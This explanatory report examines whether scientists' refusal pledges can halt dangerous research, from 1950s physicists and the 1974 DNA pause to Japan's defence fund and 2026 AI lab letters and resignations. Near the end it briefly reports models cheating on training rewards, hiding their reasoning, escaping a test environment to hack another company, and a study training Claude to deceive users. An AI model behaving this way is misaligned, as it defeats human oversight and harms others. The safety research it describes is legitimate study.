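The best survey evidence dates from autumn 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

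Those are large numbers, but threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and saying in a survey that you would do either is easier still. Only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Even if 31% of the supply withdrew, employment would fall by only about 6% in the model above, assuming replacements were easy to attract.

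Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found milder views when it asked a broader question. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. According to CSET, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. A later CSET note reported that most technology professionals in a second survey were also willing to do defence work.

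The surveys don't really conflict, because most defence work isn't on autonomous weapons. They suggest that a pledge against a narrow and widely disliked kind of work could attract many researchers, while one against all military work would leave plenty of willing replacements. Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's disputes with AI companies, which could have moved opinion in either direction. The staff letters of 2026 show that opposition persists, but not how common it is, since people who disagree don't sign.

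### Does AI that does research weaken the refusers?

AI agents that can do research give employers another source of replacements. The computer workers in the gun experiment were only automated bids, but they guaranteed that every job would be done and capped what people could charge, as capable substitutes would in a labour market.

In the wage model, demand for people becomes more elastic when AI is a good substitute for them, because an employer can respond to higher pay by buying more computing instead. If the elasticity of demand, d, rises from 0.5 to 2 while the elasticity of supply, s, stays at 2, a 10% refusal reduces human employment by 5% instead of 2%, but raises pay by only 2.5% instead of 4%. The refusal would look more successful if judged by the number of staff, but the project might lose less work than before because AI would be doing what the refusers had done. To find out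 whether a refusal slowed a project, investigators will increasingly have to measure the project's results rather than count its employees.

AI could also make a few people harder to replace. If agents do most of the routine work, a project may depend more on the researchers who choose its direction, judge the results and build the models. Their refusal would affect everything the agents do.

The little evidence from 2026 fits this second possibility better for top researchers. Google DeepMind was reportedly worried about losing researchers, which suggests that AI agents can't yet replace them. A much better test would be a laboratory that lost many researchers in a dispute and tried to keep up its pace with AI agents.

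Most researchers will probably have less leverage as AI agents improve. Refusing also can't undo past work, so staff who have built a general model can refuse to improve it, but they can't take back the version their employer has sold.

### How could a conditional pledge help?

Someone who refuses alone may give up a job and change nothing. A conditional pledge is meant to avoid this by taking effect only if a stated event happens or enough other people join, so that signers keep their jobs if too few people sign.

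Suppose a researcher values keeping her job at 10 units and stopping the project at 100. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her refusal would decide whether the project stops, a 10% chance that enough others will refuse without her, and an 85% chance that too few will refuse even if she does. If she refuses unconditionally, she gives up 10 for certain in return for a 5% chance of 100, which is worth 5, so she loses 5 on average.

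If she signs a conditional pledge instead, she loses nothing in the most likely case, where too few people join. She has a 5% chance of gaining 90, which is the value of stopping the project minus the value of her job, and a 10% chance of giving up her job when the others would have succeeded anyway. On average she gains 3.5, so the condition makes refusing a reasonable bet for her, even though she cares no more about stopping the project than before.

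It doesn't remove the temptation to let others make the sacrifice. In the 10% case she would have done better not to sign. Organisers can reduce this temptation by setting the threshold so high that every signature is likely to be needed, but then a few holdouts can prevent the pledge from ever taking effect.

If the threshold is too low, a pledge can take effect without reducing the amount of work done. In the example of the 4,000 proposals, if the pledge took effect at 1,000 signatures, all the signers would lose their grants and the office would have as many projects as before. The right threshold depends on how many capable people are outside the group, which organisers seldom know. They would do better to count only signatures from people with the skills the project needs.

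Organisers can also keep names secret until the pledge reaches its threshold. This protects early signers from their employers and keeps a slow start from discouraging others. But signers have to trust whoever holds the list, and they have to trust each other, since someone could sign and then quietly keep working after the pledge takes effect.

If a pledge depends on an event, outsiders should be able to tell when that event has happened. For example, signers might pledge to refuse work if their employer signs a contract without a ban on autonomous weapons, which is fairly easy to check if the contract is public. If they instead pledge to refuse work once their model "becomes dangerous", people can easily disagree about whether it has, and they would be disagreeing when signers have the most to lose by saying yes.

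Conditional pledges make less sense for people who refuse because they don't want to be complicit. Someone who believes the work is wrong in itself has no reason to continue until enough colleagues object, and promising to stop only if others do may weaken the moral message. A conditional pledge might have helped to organise the general refusal that David Parnas had in mind, but he would have had to stay on the missile defence advisory panel in the meantime.

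## Have scientists' refusals ever stopped a line of work?

Scientists have halted a line of work by refusing to do it, but the clearest case was brief and involved few laboratories. In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments for about seven months, and no one is known to have openly defied the pause. Most Japanese universities stayed out of a military research fund for several years, but the fund found other applicants. People most often credit a 1957 refusal by West German physicists with stopping a weapon, but it probably achieved much less.

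### Did 18 physicists kill a German bomb?

On 5 April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were just a further development of artillery. In *60 Jahre Göttinger Erklärung*, Braun identifies Adenauer's remarks that day as the immediate trigger for the Göttingen declaration, which 18 nuclear scientists published a week later. They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born.

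In 1957, the scientists who became known as the Göttinger Achtzehn (Göttingen Eighteen) wrote that a tactical nuclear weapon was as destructive as a normal atomic bomb. They advised West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons and promised not to take part in making, testing or using any.

The signers made up a large share of the senior people who could have led a bomb project, though nobody seems to have counted the others. The Allies had banned applied nuclear research in West Germany until 1955, so few people had recent experience. The government also needed the signers for its reactor programme. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?*, a history written for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, Hahn was a deputy chairman of the German Atomic Commission under Franz Josef Strauß, who was defence minister by 1957. Heisenberg and another signer, Otto Haxel, were members.

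No signer of the 1957 Göttingen Manifesto is known to have worked on nuclear weapons afterwards, but none is known to have had the chance. After Chancellor Adenauer met several of the signers on 17 April, the government announced that West Germany would not produce its own nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask scientists to help develop them.

The declaration's effect is easier to judge if we separate three things the government might have wanted. The first was American tactical weapons for the West German army, which were the subject of the public argument. According to *Kampf dem Atomtod*, the United States had said in 1956 that it was willing in principle to supply such weapons to its European allies. This plan didn't need German physicists, and it went ahead. Parliament approved it in March 1958, and the army acquired missiles and aircraft that could carry American warheads, which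 stayed in American custody. The United States had kept its own nuclear weapons in the country since 1955.

The second was a bomb made in West Germany, which Adenauer had already renounced in the 1954 treaties that let the country rearm and join NATO. The scientists were therefore refusing work that their government had promised its allies it would not do.

The third was a bomb made with other countries, which the treaties did not clearly rule out. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauß wanted the capacity to produce nuclear arms, not only tactical weapons. The association that published his study grew out of the same movement as the declaration, so it was hardly neutral, but later events support him. In the year after the declaration, Strauß made secret agreements with the French and Italian defence ministers to cooperate on nuclear weapons, so the declaration had not made the government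 give up on the bomb. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement when he returned to power in France in 1958.

The signers also pledged to keep promoting peaceful atomic energy. A civilian reactor programme provides much of the knowledge, and potentially the plutonium, that a country would need to build a bomb later, so a signer could have helped create the capacity Kollert describes without breaking the pledge.

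The treaties, the allies' opposition and American protection better explain why Germany didn't build a bomb than the declaration does. The best argument for the declaration's influence is that it made support for nuclear weapons politically damaging. The University of Göttingen credits it with heralding the "fight the nuclear death" movement, which spread across West Germany in 1958. But Adenauer won his largest election victory five months after the declaration, and he told de Gaulle in 1963 that Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world events forced it to. A record of officials shelving a plan because they couldn't find physicists would strengthen the case for the declaration, but none seems to have come to light.

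Lorenz, who wrote a dissertation on the signers, describes them as a "blocked elite" who acted together but had different motives. Some may have cared as much about their influence over nuclear policy as about the bomb.

### Why did biologists keep to the pause of 1974?

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* promising to put off two kinds of experiment and asking scientists everywhere to do the same. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

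Only eleven people signed, far fewer than the thousands who refused SDI money, but they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method the year before. Few laboratories could use it, and many of those needed materials from the signers. Cohen made recipients of his DNA carrier agree not to use it for certain risky experiments. The signers were therefore a large share of the people able to do the work, and they had some control over who else could do it.

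The pause was also short. The signers planned a conference to decide what to do next, and about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that matched its risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

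Scientists who stopped for seven months risked falling behind only if rivals kept working, so each laboratory had a selfish reason to want everyone to observe the pause. The physicists who refused SDI money had no such protection from rivals, because other researchers received the grants.

Funders then replaced the promise with rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders. It mattered that the rules were binding, because some researchers broke them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried a form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH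 took away some of his funding. A voluntary pause would probably have been hard to sustain for many years under that kind of competition.

The refusal worked partly because biologists feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves, and most of them wanted the research to continue. It did continue, and in 1978 researchers produced human insulin in bacteria. The NIH began to relax its rules soon afterwards, as the feared accidents didn't happen. The refusal delayed the work and made it more careful, which was all the signers had asked for.

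The moratorium also did not restrain scientists working in secret. The Soviet Union was expanding a hidden biological weapons programme in the same years, and its scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria, which was close to the first kind of experiment Berg's group had put off. "Wide adherence" therefore fairly describes only open science.

### Can the same approach prevent mirror bacteria?

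Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for research aimed at making one.

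This is a recommendation rather than a refusal pledge, but some of the scientists who made it were giving something up. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. As in 1974, the recommendation came from people close to the work, at a time when few others could do it.

The differences matter more for whether the call will hold. The 1974 pause was meant to last until a conference, whereas this one is meant to last indefinitely. This one also began much earlier in the technology's development. The scientists who made the call thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so we would expect none to exist in 2026 even without the call. The call will only really be tested once a laboratory could make one within a year or two.

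A big advantage of stopping early is that few careers or companies depend on the work yet, but scientists have to decide which of the earlier steps to give up. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, could help to make drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether to restrict making one. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life, but the recommendation is voluntary, and there still seems to be no binding international ban. The NIH could enforce the limits that followed the 1974 pause by withdrawing funding, but no worldwide equivalent exists yet for mirror bacteria.

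### What happened when Japanese universities refused military money?

After the Second World War, Japanese scientists vowed to avoid military research, in repentance for having cooperated with the armed forces (The Japan Times, 2017). The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It renewed the promise in 1967, after it came out that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan.

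The defence ministry tested that promise in 2015 by starting a fund for basic research with both civilian and military uses. In March 2017 the council reaffirmed its two earlier statements, objected that the fund would give the government too much influence over research, and asked universities to screen applications. Unlike the SDI pledge, the council's statements weren't signed by individual researchers, and the council couldn't punish anyone. But the universities' response can be tracked through the ministry's annual count of applications.

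| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | All applications | From universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 109 | 58 | 53% |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 120 | 9 | 8% |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 91 | 12 | 13% |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 102 | 11 | 11% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 119 | 23 | 19% |
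| 2024 | 10.4 | 203 | 44 | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 340 | 123 | 36% |
| 2026 | – | 560 | 291 | 52% |

The budgets come from the defence ministry's outline of the fund, and the 2019 row covers only that year's main call for proposals.

The largest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came before the council's 2017 statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The odds probably discouraged some applicants. In the first year, the ministry made only nine awards from 109 applications, one of its officials wrote in CISTEC Journal (2015). The older norm may also have contributed. Japan Press Weekly's *Two-thirds of Japanese researchers oppose military-university cooperation* (2015) reported a survey that found widespread opposition, and Study International reported in January 2017 that several universities were already opting out.

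The best evidence that the refusal worked comes from 2017. The fund's budget grew eighteenfold that year, and applications from companies and public institutes rose from 21 to 82. Universities sent 22, one fewer than the year before. If their applications had grown as fast as everyone else's, they would have sent about 90. That estimate is probably too high, because the larger grants may have suited companies better, but it is hard to explain why university applications did not rise with the budget unless something was holding scientists back. University applications then fell to eight in 2019. According to Japan Press Weekly (2019), the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi thought the council's objection might be responsible, though he also complained that some institutions had begun to apply habitually.

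Adherence was high between 2017 and 2022 but never complete. Japanese scientists also had some contact with the military. In June 2015, university teams took part in a robot contest that the Pentagon's research agency sponsored.

There is much less evidence of deterrence. The fund's budget stayed at around 10 billion yen a year throughout, and companies and public institutes submitted more than enough applications to use it. In 2019, the worst year for universities, the ministry still had 57 applicants for 16 awards. The ministry may have missed some good university research, but nobody seems to have compared the results.

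The refusal then collapsed. University applications rose from 11 in 2022 to 123 in 2025, according to the defence ministry (2025), and to 291 in 2026, according to the newspaper Sekai Nippo. The 2026 total was 26 times the 2022 figure, and the universities' share returned to its 2015 level. Universities also won about 60% of the 47 awards in 2026, up from 8 of 25 (32%) in 2024, when they submitted only 44 applications.

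Two likely causes both date from 2022, which makes them difficult to separate. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and that summer the council acknowledged that research had become hard to divide neatly into civilian and military. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University called the council's position since then "more balanced" in a South China Morning Post interview relayed by Vesti. Money also mattered. The government had been cutting its support for national universities, and by 2025 the ministry had added a new kind of grant worth up to 2 billion yen over five years. But money alone can't explain the timing, since the fund was already about as large in 2017.

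People disagree about whether the change is a loss. The peace researcher Takao Takahara told University World News in 2017 that the fund was a clear attempt to draw academics into military development. Sekai Nippo's columnist thought the council had wrongly created an atmosphere in which universities couldn't take the money, and welcomed the rise in applications as a victory for academic freedom. Jack Ruina made much the same complaint about the SDI boycott.

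The government now wants to go further. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy to help researchers join defence projects "without hesitation" and to build secure research areas at universities and national institutes, Toyo Keizai reports. In November the Korean news agency Newspim, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported plans for permanent defence research centres at universities by fiscal 2031. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi has said that academics' attitudes have changed markedly, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*. The figures support his claim, though he has an interest in encouraging that impression.

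### Why did Hans Bethe go back?

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during World War II, and few American physicists would have been harder to replace. In autumn 1949 Edward Teller asked him to return and work on a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Bethe was tempted, but he refused after talking with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what would be left after a war fought with such weapons.

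President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway. A few days later, Bethe and 11 other physicists asked the government to promise never to use it first. The physicists did not pledge to refuse work on the bomb, so Bethe's refusal was only a personal decision.

Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb lasted less than a year. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he started to help, at first partly because he hoped to show that the bomb was impossible. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists could find it too. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos, and the United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb that November.

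Bethe later said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to argue for disarmament from the inside. He added that "sometimes I wish I were a more consistent idealist". His first reason was at least partly true, since the hydrogen bomb project had recruited John Wheeler, Enrico Fermi and other excellent physicists, including some who had opposed it. Fermi had called the weapon evil in October 1949 but was helping with the calculations by the following summer.

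It is unclear whether Bethe's absence slowed the hydrogen bomb project. Teller complained bitterly that he couldn't get enough good people. But the main obstacle in 1950 was that the existing design didn't work, and more staff would not necessarily have fixed that. A physicist of Bethe's ability might, however, have supplied a new idea. At most, his refusal delayed the project by some months.

Bethe's change of mind shows how easily a refusal can be reversed when it depends on one person's view of the world. The case for refusing had looked different to him in peacetime, and no colleagues were relying on him to keep a joint promise. Such a promise might have made him hesitate, although a war that frightened him would have frightened many of his colleagues too. In 1995, at 89, he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons.

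### The biologists' pledge of 1987

In November 1987 American biologists and chemists copied the SDI boycott's method. They pledged "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents, as reproduced in Science for the People. Just over 200 had signed within about two months. By then more than 100 university and company laboratories were working for the Pentagon's biological research programme, and the budget request for chemical and biological programmes was more than five times its 1980 level, adjusted for inflation.

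The word "knowingly" made the pledge very easy to keep. The United States had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so the Pentagon described all its biological research as defensive. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who helped start the pledge, argued that the same data could be used for both defence and attack. He was probably right about much of this research, but a signer who took money for vaccine research could sincerely say she wasn't helping to make weapons.

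King's own department showed how hard it was to refuse such money. Most of the biologists at a faculty meeting voted against seeking Navy funding for a teaching programme. Supporters of the funding then asked for a second meeting. The department's chairman opened it by warning that the administration would count a refusal against their budget, and this time the majority voted to seek the money.

Nobody seems to have tracked what the signers did later, and there is no sign that the pledge slowed the Pentagon's research. The same campaigners had more success with legislation. They were already backing a bill to extend the treaty's ban to private individuals and companies, and Congress passed such a law in 1990.

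### The conditions in each case

| Case | Signers' share of those able to do the work | Did they have real work to refuse? | Time limit | Binding rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen, 1957 | Large among senior experts | None known | None | A treaty already banned making the bomb at home | No German bomb, mostly for other reasons |
| DNA pause, 1974 | High, with few capable laboratories | Yes | About seven months | Funders' rules from 1976 | Work paused, then resumed with precautions |
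| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Probably high, but uncounted | Yes, for a few | None | No worldwide ban | Too early to judge |
| Japan, 2017 | No individual signers | Yes | None | Only universities' own policies | Most universities stayed out until about 2022, but the fund continued |
| Bethe, 1949 | One leading physicist | Yes | None | None | He returned, and the bomb worked |
| Biologists, 1987 | Small | For some | None | The 1972 treaty, then a US law in 1990 | No visible effect on research |

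## Have AI researchers pledged to refuse work on dangerous AI?

Researchers at the leading AI companies don't seem to have made any joint promise to refuse work on dangerous AI. They have signed several open letters about it, but in these they ask other people to act. Some researchers have resigned individually, and some companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. The closest thing to a refusal pledge is a proposal posted online in May 2026, which nobody seems to have put into practice.

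### What have they signed?

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the weapons pledge five years earlier, called on "all AI labs" to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months or longer. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter didn't ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing systems. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter received 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

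Most signers were asking others to stop, but a few ran AI companies themselves, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, so the request to "all AI labs" applied to them too. They hadn't explicitly promised to refrain from training a model bigger than GPT-4, but they would have looked like hypocrites if they had done so that summer.

The October 2025 statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, is stronger in one way, because its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set no end date. It still asks governments to act. No top executive of a major AI company signed, according to Particle News, though Leo Gao of OpenAI did. Gao was still on OpenAI's technical staff in July 2026, but the statement did not require signers to leave their jobs.

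In the third text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Automated AI development here means the stage at which AI does most of the research that improves AI. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,324 by early August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

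The signers of this statement asked only for the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary, though journalists have sometimes described it as a call for a slowdown, as NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* does. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many senior people could sign because they didn't have to agree that it was time to slow down or say how bad the risks were. The laboratory scientists of 1986 made a similar choice when they wrote to Congress about SDI instead of promising to refuse SDI funding.

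On the first day, 267 signers of this mild request, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). If so many wouldn't openly sign a statement their own bosses had endorsed, far fewer people would probably sign a public promise to stop work.

### Has anyone promised to stop?

The closest thing to a joint refusal pledge that anyone has signed binds companies rather than individual researchers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. None seems to have cited the commitments as a reason for abandoning a model.

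Anthropic also promised to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. It removed this promise from its safety charter in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. Google had similarly dropped its rule against weapons work a year earlier.

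Among AI researchers, a pledge to refuse work on dangerous AI exists only as a proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Its author took the idea partly from the biologists who had stopped working towards mirror life. Each signer would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The author left K and N blank.

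Walking away could mean taking leave, striking, or coming to work and doing only safety research. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had joined. In the meantime, it would publish a count for each company without naming the companies. The author planned to begin by surveying staff about which version of the pledge they would sign, but wasn't in a position to lead the project and offered it to anyone who was.

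The trigger would be very hard to meet, because the pledge would take effect only if enough people signed at every lab on the author's provisional list. The list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might risk more than their jobs by organising a stoppage. The author also had no safe way to check that signers worked at these labs without alerting their employers. But dropping the Chinese labs might put off Western researchers, who would be stopping while competitors carried on.

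AI researchers have once made a joint threat to resign, and it worked, but they weren't refusing dangerous work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The signers would have continued building the same technology at Microsoft, and many stood to lose money if a planned sale of employees' shares fell through. A researcher who refuses to build dangerous AI is unlikely to have either a job waiting or a financial reason to refuse.

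| Date | Who signed | What they asked for or promised | Would it make signers stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 31,810 people | AI labs should pause training above GPT-4 for six months | No |
| November 2023 | Over 700 OpenAI staff | They would resign unless the board did | Only at OpenAI, since they planned to continue at Microsoft |
| May 2024 | 16 companies | Not to develop a model whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds | Yes, if a company decides it has reached that point |
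| October 2025 | About 134,000 people | A prohibition on superintelligence | No |
| May 2026 | Apparently nobody (a proposal) | To stop capability work for some months if enough others join | Yes, if enough people joined |
| July 2026 | 1,324 AI company staff | US support for tools to pace development | No |

### What did the signers do next?

Musk is the best-known signer of the 2023 letter to have built the AI he wanted others to pause. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that he signed it and then joined the AI race with his own lab, xAI, but he had already registered the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter came out. When he launched xAI in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

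Musk may not have broken the letter's literal terms. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months were over, and it was weaker than GPT-4. But the letter had asked labs to spend the pause agreeing on shared safety rules, and Musk spent it building a competitor. Every other lab could have used his reason for going ahead to justify ignoring the letter. He could defend himself by pointing to the letter's exact wording, as he could with his promise about autonomous weapons, but most readers of the letter would probably find that unconvincing.

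Mostaque's case is milder because the language models Stability AI released in April 2023 were small and far below the letter's limit. Leahy has been more consistent and now works for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation.

The heads of the big labs came closer to making a promise of their own in September 2026. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote in an essay. Altman and Musk soon agreed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Altman had told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. None of them is reported to have named a date, a model size or anything else that an outsider could check.

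It is hard to tell whether the companies have slowed down. OpenAI had already halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Google and Meta both released new models in October, but probably did most of the work on them before the September statements. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

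### Do staff who think the models unsafe refuse to work on them?

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training stopped, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests that reward them during training and were increasingly hiding their reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

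The published accounts of this report don't mention anyone refusing to train, test or improve a model. Some people may have refused without outsiders hearing of it, for instance by asking to move to a safety team. But if open refusals had been widespread, reports about worried staff would probably have mentioned them. It is also unclear how common these worries are, since the evidence comes from two dozen sources who chose to talk to a journalist, not from a survey.

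Staff have mostly tried persuasion. The Irish Times reported that in September some of them urged executives to pause, and others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

The clearest refusals have come from people acting alone. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other researchers not to accept that "it's happening anyway".

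Anthropic could presumably replace one researcher, so it can't have lost much labour when Coxon resigned. But his post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Amodei's essay appeared that weekend. Senior staff who stayed publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identified this as the difference from earlier departures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

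This looks like a strong legitimacy effect, though Coxon can't be the only cause. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Over a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. The effect may also wear off. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and admitted that his announcement had become "something of a cliché", according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

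A resignation also isn't always a refusal to do the work. Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. Coxon had moved there from OpenAI because he thought Anthropic was more cautious. Alberto points out in *The Singularity Paradox* that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded AI companies, and that Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. If researchers do write a pledge, they will have to decide whether signers may do the same work for a company they trust more.

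### Why is this harder than refusing to build a weapon?

A physicist who turned down SDI money kept her university salary and could still apply to the Air Force for funding. A researcher employed to train frontier models cannot refuse work she fears without losing her job. If she is in the United States on a skilled worker's visa, she has about 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor.

She would probably give up a lot of money as well. The best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each to their employers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within the next year, so this is an especially expensive time to leave. (It may get easier afterwards, when many of these people will be rich and free to sell.)

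*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that if a company pauses, staff who are angry about it might join a competitor and speed up its work. It suggests giving capability researchers early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave. A refusal pledge could also speed up a competitor's work, if colleagues who didn't sign moved to a lab that was still training models.

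It is also hard to define what researchers should refuse to work on. Signers of a pledge against "superintelligence" might not find out that they had built it until it was too late to refuse. A pledge against "AI that improves itself" would also be hard to apply, because companies already use their models to help build better ones, and there is no obvious point at which the models stop helping and take over the work. The 2023 letter set a clear limit at the level of GPT-4, but AI has advanced so far since then that the same limit would now forbid nearly all frontier work.

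Narrower promises would be easier to write. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of looped transformers, models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it out in readable text. Researchers could promise not to build these models while continuing their other work. But a company could obey such a pledge and still build something dangerous in another way.

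Exempting safety work doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023 Hubinger was training a version of Claude to deceive its users, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes the experiment and explains Anthropic's view that leading on safety requires building advanced models. That view is reasonable, since a weak model may not be capable of the behaviour researchers need to study. But it also means that a safety researcher depends on colleagues who make the models stronger, and her results may help them. For example, training models on people's ratings began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

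Many AI researchers also hope that the technology they fear will bring great benefits. The physicists who boycotted SDI mostly thought it would never work, so they had little to lose if it failed. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, but he also expects AI to help end disease and poverty. Someone who believes both will find it much harder to promise to stop work, and may want to slow down instead.

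### Would the companies notice if researchers refused?

AI researchers who refused dangerous work would probably influence their employers, because few people have frontier expertise and a few firms employ most of them. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required. Wiblin argues similarly in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that criticism from staff has worked remarkably well so far, partly because companies are afraid of becoming known as the bad guys and losing the people they need.

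The success of the OpenAI staff in 2023 supports this, and so does the list of signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. A promise by its most senior signers to stop work under some condition would have covered scientific leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. No group of SDI signers had comparable control over the project they opposed. The best comparison is the biologists of 1974, who included the inventors of the method they put off using.

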